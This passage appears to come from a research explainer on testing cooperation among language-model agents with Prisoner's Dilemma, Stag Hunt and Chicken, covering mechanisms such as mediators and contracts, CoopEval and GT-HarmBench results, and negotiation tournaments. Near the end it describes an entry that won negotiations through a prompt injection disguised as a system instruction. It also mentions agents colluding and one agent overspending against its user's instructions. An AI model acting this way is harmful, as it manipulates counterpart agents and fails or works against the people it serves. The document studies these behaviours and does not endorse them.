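| Wants to finish ahead | D | D | D | D |
| Always picks the label that stands for D | D | D | D | D |

All but one of these players defect in the Prisoner's Dilemma, so a test that used only that game couldn't tell the defectors apart. The other three games separate a selfish player who trusts its partner from one who doesn't. A selfish player who thinks its partner has between a 1/3 and 2/3 chance of cooperating defects in every game except Harmony. The tester should state the probability that the partner cooperates in the prompt, for example by saying that the partner is a program that cooperates 90% of the time. Otherwise the model may expect different behavior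 from its partner when the payoffs change.

The last two players defect in every game. Swapping the labels identifies the one with a favourite label, because it switches to C. A model that still defects in Harmony after the swap either is trying to beat its partner or has misunderstood the payoffs. Asking it what each player would get in each cell, again in a separate conversation, helps to distinguish the two.

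GT-HarmBench's scores already show signs of such profiles. DeepSeek V3.2 defected in most of the Prisoner's Dilemmas, rarely reached the stag in Stag Hunt and usually swerved in Chicken, like a selfish player who expects the worst of its partner. Gemini 3 Flash also defected in most of the Prisoner's Dilemmas but hunted stag with its copy 85% of the time, like a selfish player who trusts its partner more. GPT-5.2 fits neither description, because its copies cooperated more often in the Prisoner's Dilemma (59%) than in Stag Hunt (31%), the reverse of what a selfish player would do. The two games use different stories, which may explain this result, and running GPT-5.2 on the four tables above would be an inexpensive way to find out.

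## Testing ways to restore cooperation

Once a tester knows whether greed, fear or a misread payoff table caused a failure, it makes sense to try a remedy for that cause. Researchers call such a remedy a mechanism, meaning a rule added to a game to make cooperation worthwhile or easier to reach. The table shows what five mechanisms should do when two players who care only about their own points play a standard game once.

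| Mechanism | Prisoner's Dilemma | Stag Hunt | Chicken |
|---|---|---|---|
| The players exchange messages that bind nobody | No help | Helps if they believe each other | May settle who yields, or cause a crash |
| One player commits to a move and the other sees it | No help | Both hunt stag | No crash, but the one who commits takes the 4 |
| A mediator privately recommends a move to each player | No help | Both hunt stag | No crash, and a fairer split |
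| A mediator plays for everyone who delegates to it | Both cooperate | Both hunt stag | Both can swerve |
| A defector pays the other player more than 1 point | Both cooperate | Both hunt stag | Both swerve, if both sign |

Messages, visible commitments and recommendations do not change the payoffs, so a player in the Prisoner's Dilemma still earns 1 point more by defecting. *CoopEval* excludes all three from its benchmark for this reason.

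### Messages that bind nobody

Economists call a message cheap talk if it is free to send and nobody enforces it. If one agent in the Prisoner's Dilemma promises to cooperate, its partner still scores highest by defecting, whether or not it believes the promise. If messages raise cooperation in a Prisoner's Dilemma played once, the players must care about something besides their own points, such as keeping a promise, or they have misunderstood the game.

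In Stag Hunt, a message can change a player's best move. If hearing "stag" raises a hunter's estimate that its partner will hunt stag from 40% to 80%, the estimate passes the 50% threshold above which stag is the better choice.

The game theorist Robert Aumann objected to this reasoning in *Nash Equilibria Are Not Self-Enforcing* (1990). In the standard table, a player who means to hunt hare gets 3 if its partner hunts stag and only 1 if its partner also hunts hare, so it too gains if its partner believes it will hunt stag. Players would send the same message whichever animal they meant to hunt, so the listener would learn nothing from it. One answer is that a player who expects to be believed has no reason to lie, because hunting stag with its partner earns 4 and lying earns 3. The objection therefore matters most for players who doubt they will be believed.

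Experiments with people suggest that messages help players cooperate in a Stag Hunt, but less so when a player can gain by lying. In *Communication in Coordination Games* (1992), Cooper, DeJong and colleagues used a game in which stag paid each player 1,000 if both hunted it, and hare always paid 800. Without messages, pairs almost never hunted stag together. They did so about half the time when one player could announce a move, and about nine times in ten when both could. But a hare hunter in that game had nothing to gain by lying, because hare paid the same whatever the other player did. In *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?* (2001), Clark, Kay and Sefton compared a similar game with one in which a hare hunter could gain by lying, and found messages less effective in the second.

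A tester can run the same comparison with agents. In the standard table, a hare hunter earns 2 more points if its partner hunts stag than if its partner hunts hare, so it has a reason to lie about its own plans. In a second game, hunting hare always earns 2 points, which removes that reason. Hunting stag is still the better choice only if the partner is more than 1/2 likely to do the same. If messages work much better in the second game, the agents probably allow for the possibility of a lie.

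Messages are more dangerous in Chicken. Each driver would like to announce that it will go straight, but if both do, the announcements don't settle who will swerve. A promise to swerve is worse, because the other driver does best to go straight if it believes the promise.

### One word among four models

*Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (Madmoun and Lahlou, 2025) tested the effect of messages between language models in a Stag Hunt with four players. Each player got 10 points if all four hunted stag. If anyone hunted hare, the stag hunters got nothing, and a hare was always worth 3. An agent should hunt stag only if it thinks there is more than a 30% chance that the other three all will. If they decide independently, that requires about 67% confidence in each of them.

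In one version, every player broadcast a single word before choosing. Some groups had four different models (Mixtral 8x22B, Qwen2.5 72B, Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek-V3), and others had two pairs of models from the same family.

| Group | Cooperation without messages | With one word each |
|---|---|---|
| Four different models | 0.0% | 48.3% |
| Two same-family pairs | 52.2% | 50.0% |

The paired groups' payoffs imply that they cooperated fully when they could send messages, although the second row seems to show that messages had no effect on them. Their average payoff rose from 17.9 points to 30.0, with no variation. The paper says the game lasted three rounds, in which a player can earn at most 30 points, so every agent must have hunted stag every time, a cooperation rate of 100%. One explanation that fits both the payoffs and the reported rate is that the software counted the broadcasts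 as moves. Each player then made two choices a round, only one of which could be a stag hunt, so the highest possible rate was 50%. If so, the mixed groups' true rate was about 97%, and messages led to almost complete cooperation.

The agents quickly settled on the word "stag", which made up 73% of messages in cooperative rounds. Words like "together" worked less well, perhaps because they don't name a move. Some of the effect may come from the prompt, since only the message version told agents that their goal was to send a word that would help them coordinate. The experiment also doesn't test Aumann's objection, because a hare was worth 3 whatever the others did.

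#### Practice that made things worse

Madmoun and Lahlou also tried to teach cooperation through practice. The same four models played a series of games, and after each game Claude Opus 4.1 wrote a short lesson that was added to the models' next prompts. The final game was a ten-round Public Goods game in which a player could spend 1 token to take 3 from another.

| Practice before the final game | Average payoff |
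|---|---|
| None | 211.7 |
| A short Public Goods game | 199.0 |
| Three games in random order | 182.0 |
| Three games, from simple to complex | 153.6 |

The researchers blame "learned pessimism". The agents first played very short Prisoner's Dilemmas, concluded that cooperation fails, and carried that conclusion into a game where it could have succeeded. Pessimism can't be the whole explanation, because an agent that contributed nothing for ten rounds would keep its 200 tokens, and every contribution raises the group's total. The average could fall below 200 only if the agents punished each other, so the lessons seem to have made them more destructive as well as more pessimistic. Madmoun and Lahlou acknowledge that lessons starting with a game like Stag Hunt might have worked better.

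### A mediator for Chicken

Two drivers who choose independently in the mixed equilibrium crash a quarter of the time and average 2 points. They can do better with a mediator that only makes recommendations. For example, the mediator could pick one of three outcomes with equal chance: both swerve, only the first driver swerves, or only the second does. It then tells each driver only their own move, and both drivers know how it chooses.

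| The mediator's advice | What the driver can infer | Swerving earns | Going straight earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go straight | The other driver's advice is to swerve | 3 | 4 |
| Swerve | The other driver's advice is equally likely to be either move | 2 | 2 |

If each driver expects the other to obey the mediator, neither gains by disobeying. They never crash, and each averages (3 + 1 + 4)/3, or about 2.67. Tossing a coin in public to decide who yields would also prevent crashes, but each driver would average only 2.5 because they would never both swerve. The mediator's arrangement is an example of a correlated equilibrium, an idea Aumann introduced in 1974.

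The mediator's advice to each driver has to stay private, because a driver who learned that both had been told to swerve would go straight and get a payoff of 4 instead of 3. For the two agents at the loading bay, a booking system could act as the mediator, as long as neither agent could read the other's message.

A driver told to swerve is only just willing to obey, since swerving and going straight both earn 2 on average. A tester can give the driver an incentive to obey by having the mediator tell both drivers to swerve one time in five and tell only one to swerve the rest of the time, choosing each driver equally often. A driver told to swerve then earns an average of 1.67 by swerving and 1.33 by going straight, and the overall average payoff falls only slightly, to 2.6.

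People follow this kind of advice selectively. In *Correlated Equilibria, Good and Bad* (2010), Duffy and Feltovich gave players private recommendations in Chicken. The players followed them only if obeying was an equilibrium and also paid better than the game's Nash equilibria. A tester can check whether language models are as selective by raising the chance of "both swerve" to one half. The drivers would average 2.75 if both obeyed, but a driver told to swerve would expect 2.67 from going straight and 2.33 from obeying. An agent that still swerves is following the advice for some reason other than its own payoff.

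### Delegation and payment

A mediator that makes moves for the players can help in the Prisoner's Dilemma, while one that only recommends moves can't. Each player may delegate its decision to the mediator or choose for itself. If both delegate, the mediator cooperates for both. If only one does, the mediator defects for that player. Delegating becomes a third option in the payoff table, alongside cooperating and defecting.

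| | C | D | Delegate |
|---|---|---|---|
| **C** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 | 0, 4 |
| **D** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| **Delegate** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 | 3, 3 |

Delegating is never worse than defecting, and it is better when the other player also delegates. This holds because the mediator cooperates when both players delegate but defects for a lone delegator. If it cooperated for a lone delegator too, delegating would be the same as choosing C, and a defector could exploit the delegator.

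Payments between players change the game more directly. Suppose both players sign a contract under which anyone who defects pays the other 1.5 points. Exploiting a cooperator now earns 2.5 instead of 4, and the cooperator gets 1.5 instead of 0. If both defect, their payments cancel and each still gets 1. Cooperating therefore earns more than defecting against both a cooperator (3 instead of 2.5) and a defector (1.5 instead of 1). As with a flat penalty for defecting, any payment above 1 point makes cooperating the better choice in all three standard games. The two agents that share a quota would need a payment of more than 100 answers.

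Each player also has to be willing to sign. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, signing raises a selfish player's expected payoff from 1 to 3. In Chicken, a player who expects the other to yield may refuse, because signing would lower its payoff from 4 to 3.

### How CoopEval compares the mechanisms

*CoopEval* (International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026) tests several of these remedies on the same six models. It uses four games, including the Prisoner's Dilemma, with T=3, R=2, P=1 and S=0, and a Public Goods game for three players. In the Traveler's Dilemma, two sellers each choose a price from 2 to 5. If the prices differ, both receive the lower price, with a bonus of 2 for the cheaper seller and a loss of 2 for the other, so each wants to undercut its rival until both charge 2. In the Trust Game, one player decides whether to invest more with another, who decides whether to share the proceeds.

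The researchers tested these mechanisms:

- **Repetition.** The same players meet again with a probability of 80% after each round, and each sees the last three rounds.
- **Reputation.** The same chance of another round applies, but partners change at random. In the basic form an agent sees its partner's recent rounds. In the fuller form it also sees how the people that partner met had behaved earlier, and so on back.
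- **Mediation.** Players can delegate their move to a mediator whose full plan they know.
- **Contracts.** Players can sign an agreement that attaches a payment to each move. It takes effect only if everybody signs.

For mediation and contracts, each model proposed a design, then the models voted for every design they approved of. The game used the one with the most votes. The researchers ran every repeated game for 15 rounds and weighted each round's payoff by the probability of reaching that round, which avoids noise from games ending early by chance.

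#### What the theorem promises

The researchers prove that all of these mechanisms can support cooperation in principle. If a game has a Nash equilibrium and another outcome that every player prefers to it, then mediation and contracts each allow an equilibrium with the payoffs of the better outcome. The same holds for repetition and the fuller form of reputation if another round is likely enough. These equilibria are *subgame perfect*, which means that no player would gain by changing its plan at any point in the game, even after somebody has defected, so players would carry out their threats to punish.

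The proofs all resemble grim trigger. In the proof for mediation, players delegate to one particular mediator and return to the old equilibrium if a different mediator wins the vote. In the proof for contracts, anyone who cooperates receives a payment from every other player, large enough to make cooperating the dominant strategy.

Reputation needs the fuller record because the basic one shows the same entry whether an agent defected against a known defector or against a cooperator. An agent that punishes defectors therefore risks losing its good reputation. For the basic form, the researchers prove only that cooperation can be a Nash equilibrium, in which players might not want to carry out their threats. Only this weaker result applies to the experiments with repetition and reputation, because those agents saw just three past rounds.

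The theorem doesn't guarantee that players will cooperate. It is also an equilibrium for everybody to always defect and refuse every contract, because no player gains by changing strategy alone. The experiment shows which equilibrium the models reach.

#### Results in the dilemmas

The next table gives the models' average payoffs when every model played every other, on CoopEval's scale from 0 (everyone defects) to 1 (everyone cooperates).

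| Mechanism | Prisoner's Dilemma | Public Goods | Traveler's Dilemma | Trust Game | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| Repetition | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.59 |
| Reputation, basic | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.32 |
| Reputation, fuller | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.23 |
| Mediation | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| Contracts | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.80 |

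Contracts have the best average largely because of the Public Goods game, where a player can't retaliate against one defector alone but a contract can still penalize that defector. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, contracts, mediation and repetition perform similarly, and in the Trust Game repetition does best. A tester with only two agents could therefore get most of the benefit by having them meet repeatedly, without anyone to enforce a contract. Similarity scores may be another option, since Kundu and colleagues rank them among the top three in a comparison with these mechanisms.

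The averages don't show how the players divided the gains. In the Public Goods game with contracts, Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.85 points, less than the 1 point it would have earned if everyone had defected. Qwen3 30B averaged 1.78, more than the 1.5 that each player gets from full cooperation. Payments between players can't change the total, so some of the others' gains came from Claude. Claude's results varied widely over the three repeats, but a contract that restores cooperation can still leave one player worse off.

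Mediation scored lower than contracts partly because GPT-4o and Qwen3 30B often failed to delegate, even when the winning mediator was good. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with mediation, GPT-4o averaged 1.31 points, while every other model averaged at least 1.75. Agents signed contracts more consistently, and only one agent had to propose a good design. In most games, at least one proposal won every player's approval 70% to 90% of the time.

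#### Why reputation did badly

Reputation is the mechanism that most resembles a market where strangers trade, and it was the least effective. In the first round, when no agent had a record, most models already defected often in the Public Goods game and the Traveler's Dilemma. Models cooperated less with a partner that had just cooperated than with one that had no record, and they defected 80% to 100% of the time against a partner that had just defected.

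The extra information that the theorem requires made cooperation slightly less common. People also tend to judge others by simple records, and the researchers suggest that models may share this limit. But in a 2001 experiment they cite, people gave more when a stranger would repay them than when the recipient would, whereas the models did the opposite.

Making future rounds more likely also had the opposite of the expected effect. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with the basic record, the average payoff fell from 1.54 to 1.32 as the chance of another round rose from 70% to 90%. A selfish player who understood the mechanism would have had more reason to cooperate as future rounds became more likely, so the models that cooperated were probably not doing so to protect their reputations.

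#### What selection does

The researchers also simulated users switching to the models that earned most, starting with equal shares of the six models and applying a version of the replicator rule 1,000 times. The average score without a mechanism fell from 0.07 to 0.02, because models that sometimes cooperated, such as GPT-4o, lost share to those that exploited them. With repetition it rose from 0.59 to 0.99, and with mediation and contracts it reached 1.00. They could not run this test for reputation because it has no fixed pairs to compare.

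Under these mechanisms, models that cooperate with each other earn more than the rest, so selection favours them. This result is useful to designers who worry that competition will erode cooperation, but it is weaker evidence of robustness than it looks because no model changed its behaviour. The selection rule only moved users away from models that played badly, and none of the six models had been trained to beat a mechanism. A harder test would train a new agent to earn as much as possible against the others under each mechanism. Piche and colleagues trained agents this way, but without a mechanism.

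#### The same mechanisms in Stag Hunt

The researchers ran a Stag Hunt as a check, with a best possible payoff of 5.

| Mechanism | Average payoff |
|---|---|
| None | 3.67 |
| Repetition | 4.79 |
| Reputation, basic | 4.96 |
| Reputation, fuller | 4.89 |
| Mediation | 4.71 |
| Contracts | 4.33 |

The order is nearly the reverse of that in the dilemmas, with reputation moving from worst to best and contracts from best to worst. This may be because a Stag Hunt player needs only assurance that its partner will hunt stag, which a record of stag hunting provides. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a record of cooperation shows that a partner is easy to exploit. Contracts did not help Qwen3 30B, which averaged about 3.5 points with or without them, and helped GPT-4o only a little, raising its average from 3.25 to 3.53. The researchers suspect that weaker models find contracts too complicated. Selection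 alone, with no mechanism, also brought the population to 5.00, as expected in a Stag Hunt when enough players begin by hunting stag.

### When a remedy causes crashes

In GT-HarmBench, Cobben and colleagues tested five mechanisms on six models by adding a passage of text to each story. The passages described messages before play, contracts that fix the players' moves, a trusted mediator that gives private recommendations, penalties for breaking an agreement, and payments that depend on the moves. Each passage came in four styles, including a formal one and a heavily moral one.

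Without any added text, the models reached the highest total payoff in 62% of the 1,535 scenarios. All five mechanisms raised that figure, by amounts ranging from 3 percentage points for contracts to 31 for the mediator. The models that had done worst at first improved the most. DeepSeek V3.2 gained 31 points across the mechanisms and Qwen3 30B gained 26, while GPT-5 Mini gained only 4.

Messages and contracts backfired in Chicken. Both players refused to yield in 6% of games without added text, 26% with messages and 38% with contracts. This happens because a player who is sure that the other will swerve expects to earn 4 by going straight and only 3 by swerving. When the text convinces both players of this, both go straight and crash. Chicken makes up about a quarter of the scenarios, so the extra crashes alone could have reduced the overall gain from contracts by up to 8 points.

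The models in GT-HarmBench read about a binding agreement but could still choose either move, so the agreement worked as a promise about what the other player would do and did not constrain the model itself. A contract that fixed both players' moves would have made a crash in Chicken impossible. CoopEval uses the word "contract" in a different sense.

| Term | In GT-HarmBench | In CoopEval |
|---|---|---|
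| Contract | Text about an agreement that fixes the players' moves | Payments for each move, which change the payoffs |
| Mediator | Recommends a move to each player in private | Makes the move for players who delegate |

CoopEval's contracts remove the gain from exploiting a cooperator, while GT-HarmBench's leave that gain in place and make the cooperator easier to predict. The studies therefore don't contradict each other, even though contracts worked best in CoopEval and worst in GT-HarmBench. GT-HarmBench's payments are more like CoopEval's contracts, although the models only read about the payments, as they did with GT-HarmBench's contracts.

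The mediator's large gain is harder to explain. Recommendations shouldn't affect a selfish player in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Yet with the mediator, the models reached the best outcome in about 93% of all scenarios, 32% of which were Prisoner's Dilemmas. Even if they did so in every scenario of the other five games, both players must have cooperated in at least about 78% of the Prisoner's Dilemmas. The models may care about the total payoff and have needed only a sign that the other player would cooperate, or they may simply do what a trusted adviser tells them.

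A tester can tell these explanations apart by having the mediator recommend the worse move, such as hunting hare in a Stag Hunt where the model usually hunts stag. A model that cares about the total should be reluctant to follow this advice, while an obedient one will hunt hare. The moral style also needs a control story with the same moral language but no mechanism. If cooperation rises just as much with the control, the moral language is responsible rather than the mechanism.

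## Judging whether the results apply to deployed agents

A model may act differently in deployment than it does in these games. Two deployed agents that share a quota, for example, aren't given a payoff table or told that they are players. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, reports that researchers who study strategic behaviour usually test a plain language model that follows a script, without the tools and added reasoning steps that turn a model into an agent. It concludes that language models cooperate surprisingly often in games that reward self-interest and do surprisingly badly at games that require coordination. The finding about cooperation depends on the prompt, since most models in *CoopEval* defected almost every time when told to maximise their own points.

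### What the games assume

In the standard games, both players know the payoffs, choose between two moves at the same time and have equal roles, and each player is a single decision-maker. Often, some or all of these conditions don't hold for deployed agents.

A deployed agent has to estimate what it stands to gain and guess what its partner wants. In a Stag Hunt, this makes cooperation harder than a test suggests. Suppose an agent believes that a partner who wants the stag will hunt it 80% of the time, which makes stag the better choice. If the agent also thinks there is a 40% chance that the partner would hunt hare in any case, the chance that the partner hunts stag falls to 0.6 × 0.8, or 48%, and hare becomes the better choice. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, a test that uses a payoff table may instead overstate how often an agent will exploit others when it has to discover the opportunity for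 itself. The models that Cobben and colleagues tested defected far more often when they saw only numbers than when they read a story.

A test with only two moves may overstate conflict, because deployed agents can also ask a question, offer a compromise, wait or leave. It can miss partial defection too. The quota game, for example, has no row for an agent that spreads its requests over the hour but sends 10% more than its share. DeepMind's sequential social dilemmas record degrees of cooperation, but they lack a simple payoff table.

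Agents that act within milliseconds of each other can fairly be described as choosing simultaneously, but in other settings one agent can often see what the other has done. As the first section showed, seeing the other's move removes the failure to coordinate in Stag Hunt and the crash in Chicken, so a test with hidden moves overstates the risk of both. It also understates how unequal the results of Chicken can be. In a Prisoner's Dilemma played once, a player who likes to repay cooperation can do so without guessing if the other's move is visible, so the test may understate how often such players cooperate.

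Tests with equal roles tend to overstate how well the threat of retaliation protects the weaker side. Suppose two companies play a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in which mutual cooperation pays 3 a round, defecting against a cooperator pays 4, and mutual defection pays 1. One company has other suppliers to turn to, so mutual defection pays it 2.5 instead. Its partner's grim trigger gives it a reason to cooperate only if the chance of another round is at least (4 − 3)/(4 − 2.5), or 2/3. The threshold for its partner is still 1/3. If the chance is 1/2, grim trigger gives only the weaker company a reason to cooperate.

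Agents can also differ in skill, which self-play hides because two copies are equally skilled. *The Art of the Automated Negotiation*, from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), reports that buyers with weaker agents paid around 2% more in retail price negotiations than buyers whose agents matched the seller's.

### Whose interests the agent serves

In a game, the player who chooses a move also receives the payoff. A deployed agent usually chooses on behalf of a *principal*, the user or company that receives the payoff, so its defection may be loyalty to that principal. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) imagine an assistant that reserves a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can decide later. This harms the restaurants and other diners, but the assistant has done what its user wanted. In a real and more harmful case, according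 to Willis and colleagues, programs that gather training data for language models competed so aggressively to download from small code-hosting sites that they knocked some of them offline.

Cooperation can be disloyal to an agent's user for the same reason. An agent that cooperates with a defector in the standard Prisoner's Dilemma earns its user 0 instead of the 1 it would have earned by defecting. Claude 4.5 Opus was the best partner for most of the models in GT-HarmBench, which is good for the people on the other side of a deal but not necessarily for its own user.

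An agent can also fail its user without trying to benefit anyone else. In one negotiation that Stanford HAI describes, a buyer wanted to spend $500 on an iPhone that normally cost about $1,000. The buyer's agent got the price down to $900 and bought it. Testers who recorded only whether the two sides reached a deal would count this as a success, so they should also compare the result with the user's instructions.

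*CoopEval* treats choosing an agent as a game in which users pick models based on how well they have performed. If every available model either always cooperates or always defects, users choosing between them face the standard Prisoner's Dilemma. A developer that trains its model to cooperate with everybody may therefore lose users to a rival whose model doesn't. Willis and colleagues add that agents make decisions too quickly and too often for users to approve each one, so users can realistically oversee only an agent's general policy.

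It isn't obvious what policy people would approve of. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026) studied what people consider appropriate when a model acts for them in two economic games. It raises the possibility that people object to a model deciding alone how to divide money but mind less if it only accepts or rejects an offer. If so, people's judgment of a defection could depend on the agent's role as well as its move.

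### How AI agents differ from human players

Most of the evidence behind the theory comes from people, and AI agents differ from people in ways that affect all three games. One difference is that software is easy to copy, and Hammond and colleagues note that a developer can spread the cost of training a model over millions of instances. If ten people each independently insist on the nine o'clock slot half the time, all ten will insist about once in a thousand mornings. Ten copies of a model that answer the same prompt without randomness will either all insist or all give way. Tests with people, whose habits vary, can therefore understate how often a large group of agents fails all at once. Copying can also help in Stag Hunt, because copies that hunt stag will do so together.

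Developers can sometimes read an agent's strategy before it plays, as with the strategies that Willis and colleagues had language models write as programs. If agents could also read each other's programs, they could cooperate even in a Prisoner's Dilemma played only once. Suppose both players use the same program, which cooperates if the other player's program is identical and defects otherwise. A player who switches to any other program faces a defector and gets at most 1 instead of 3, so neither player gains by switching.

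A test that hides the strategies would miss this form of cooperation. But most results on such transparency are still theoretical, according to Hammond and colleagues. A model that makes a new decision in every round has no short program to read, and Willis and colleagues assume that users typically can't see the strategy their own assistant follows.

When a language model defects, the later losses fall on its user, whereas a person who defects bears them directly. In a repeated game between deployed agents, the continuation probability is the chance that the people or companies they act for will deal with each other again. A company that is 80% likely to deal again with a partner using grim trigger earns more by cooperating. But if it tells its agent to get the most out of today's deal and gives it no record of earlier ones, the agent may defect as it would in a one-off game. A test prompt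 that states the chance of another round will therefore overstate the cooperation of an agent whose working instructions never mention one.

Instructions can also override a model's preferences, whereas people in a laboratory keep most of theirs. *When Identity Overrides Incentives* (2026) had four agents play an industrialist, a government, an environmental activist and a citizen in one game, with two actions each. In one version, the researchers also instructed every agent to maximise its numerical payoff, to see whether this would weaken the influence of the roles on their choices. The result of such a test applies to a model together with its instructions, and a tester can't assume that it will hold under different ones.

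Agents may match people on average and still play differently. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026) put language-model agents into the same networks as people in an earlier Prisoner's Dilemma experiment. The agents resembled people in how they cooperated as a group, but not in how they behaved individually. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2026) had 216 people and several language models play the same bargaining games. The people and the models achieved similar total gains using different strategies. A model that matches the human cooperation rate could therefore respond quite differently to a change that would barely affect people.

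### Forecasting behaviour from a few games

The most direct way to judge a test is to see whether it predicts anything. In *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents*, a 2026 workshop paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning, Cuhel, Za and Panos analysed more than 200,000 decisions by seven frontier models. They then used a model's behaviour in only 5 to 10 scenarios to forecast how it would behave in others they had set aside. The forecasts had an average R² of 0.51, and the best reached 0.70.

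R² is the share of the variation in behaviour that a forecast accounts for. It is 0 for a forecast no better than guessing the average and 1 for a perfect one. At 0.51, the typical error is √0.49, or 70%, of the error from guessing the average. If a model's cooperation rate typically varies by 30 percentage points between scenarios, the forecast will typically be off by about 21 points. At 0.70, it would be off by about 16. Forecasts this accurate are useful for spotting a model that is likely to defect often, but not for promising that a particular agent will cooperate in a particular deal.

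Cuhel and colleagues also examined why models seem to favour copies of themselves. Models cooperated as much with a stranger as with a copy when the partner was likely to make the same choices as they did, so they were responding to the expected match rather than the partner's identity. Similarly, in the experiments on stated similarity, models cooperated more as the similarity score rose. A deployed model may therefore fail to cooperate with its own copy if nothing suggests that the two will choose alike, and another agent might win the model's cooperation by falsely claiming to think like it.

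The same instruction to be rational had opposite effects on different model families, so a company that switches model suppliers can't assume its old prompt will have the same effect. A tester would need to run new calibration games on the new model, though 5 to 10 of them cost little.

These forecasts used game scenarios to predict behavior in other game scenarios. *Measuring Behavior Portability in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a stricter check, which fits a prediction to a model's choices under some descriptions of a game and tests it on a held-out description. The seven tasks include two-move games, so a tester could apply the method directly to the three standard payoff tables.

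Few studies from 2025 or 2026 compare a model's behaviour in matrix games with its behaviour in longer tasks. It is also unclear how scores for other traits relate to behaviour in tasks. *AgentHabit* (2026) notes that a high openness score doesn't indicate whether an agent will explore several approaches to a task or settle early on one.

*You Only Align Once* (2026) comes closest to a direct comparison. The researchers trained a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters to cooperate in the Red-Black Game, a relative of the Prisoner's Dilemma. They then put 100 copies, with no further training, into Sugarscape, a simulated world where agents compete for resources and trade in pairs. Another 100 agents ran on the model without the cooperation training, and all 200 got the same prompt telling them to exploit others. Trades succeeded 91.5% of the time among the trained agents and 21.6% among the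 others.

This is encouraging evidence that cooperation learned in a small game can carry over to a larger one. It doesn't show that an untrained model's score in a small game predicts its behaviour in a larger one, which is what most testers need to know. Completed trades are also an imperfect measure of cooperation, because an agent that accepts bad terms completes more of them. Sugarscape is also a simulation, and *When Guardrails Look Effective* (2026) warns that a simulated market partly creates the behaviour that researchers attribute to the agent.

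### A tournament of negotiators

Negotiation is closer to the work of deployed agents than choosing between two moves is. Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone use agents to handle deals with suppliers, according to GlobeNewswire (2026). In February 2025, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology held a competition in which people wrote prompts for negotiating agents, and every agent faced every other. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025) covered about 120,000 negotiations, and the version published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2026 covers more than 180,000.

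The agents bargained over the price of a chair, a rental contract and the terms of a job. In the chair negotiation, one side's gain was the other's loss. The rental and job negotiations each covered several issues, so both sides could gain if each gave way on what mattered less to it. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 scored every prompt from 0 to 100 on how much it emphasised warmth (friendliness and empathy) and, separately, dominance.

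Warm agents reached deals more often and left a better impression on their counterparts. They also earned more points in the negotiations over several issues, because their warmth prevented breakdowns. But among the negotiations that ended in a deal, warm agents earned fewer points and dominant ones more. One agent, "The Art of the Deal", had instructions to use ruthless tactics, and GlobeNewswire reports that other agents routinely walked away from it.

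Vaccaro and colleagues modelled the competition on Axelrod's tournaments and compared the success of warm agents with that of his "nice" strategies. In both contests, participants' entries played a round robin and an entry's success depended on how its partners reacted, but the contests differ a good deal in other respects.

| | Axelrod's first tournament | Negotiation competition |
|---|---|---|
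| Entries | 14 programs | Prompts, all run on GPT-4o-mini |
| Each meeting | 200 rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma | One negotiation |
| "Nice" or warm | Never defects first | Has a prompt that emphasises friendliness and empathy |
| Basis of ranking | Points | Value claimed, value created, the counterpart's impression and speed |

In Axelrod's tournament, nice strategies did well because a partner could reward or punish a player for many rounds. A negotiator that meets its counterpart once can punish it only by refusing a deal. This looks more like Chicken than a Prisoner's Dilemma. If both agents insist on their terms, they get nothing, and if one gives way, it gets the smaller share. If the comparison with Chicken is right, warmth should help an agent less as more agents become warm, because a dominant agent does best among partners that yield. Each agent in the competition faced one fixed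 mix of entries, so the results can't show whether this happens.

The competition also can't prove that warmth caused the better results, because participants wrote their own prompts and the warm ones may have been better in other ways. Running the same prompt in a warm and a cold version would settle this. In an interview with Walsh in *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*, Jared Curhan, one of the researchers, suggests that warmth may matter less to a party with very poor alternatives, which may keep negotiating however coldly the other side behaves.

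Aggressive agents can also earn more despite the breakdowns. In the bargaining games with 216 people, specially built statistical agents made aggressive offers that others often rejected, but they still earned more than the people or the language models.

One entry, "Inject+Voss", sent the other agent a message that looked like a system instruction and asked it to list its offers, from the opening one to the best and final one. This is a prompt injection, an instruction an attacker hides in the text a model reads. Inject+Voss claimed more value than any other agent, although it ranked in the bottom 4% for the impression it left. A person would probably have recognised the trick. The programs in Axelrod's tournaments, like agents in a matrix game, could only cooperate or defect, so neither kind of test can reveal vulnerability to prompt injection.

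All of these agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small model that the researchers chose partly because it followed prompts faithfully. *PieArena* (2026) had newer models negotiate business-school cases and collected 167 sessions between people for comparison. It reports that the best agents negotiate at the level of business-school students. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest reusing the prompts they collected with other models, which would show whether warmth and the injection still work on newer ones.

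### When cooperation is the problem

Hammond and colleagues sort failures among AI agents into three kinds. In miscoordination, agents with the same goal fail to coordinate their actions. In conflict, agents with partly opposed goals reach an outcome that could have been better for one without being worse for any other. In collusion, agents cooperate where other people need them to compete, as in a market.

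In one example of miscoordination, two versions of GPT-3.5 were trained on different driving rules. One learned to move right for emergency vehicles, as in the United States, and the other to move left, which the researchers took to be the practice in India. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, while models without this training failed in 2. More trust between the agents wouldn't have helped, because each was following a sensible rule.

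These categories don't fit the standard games exactly. If one player exploits another in the Prisoner's Dilemma, the payoffs are 4 and 0, and no other outcome improves the loser's result without lowering the winner's. The exploitation therefore doesn't count as conflict under this definition. A tester who uses these categories should still record who lost.

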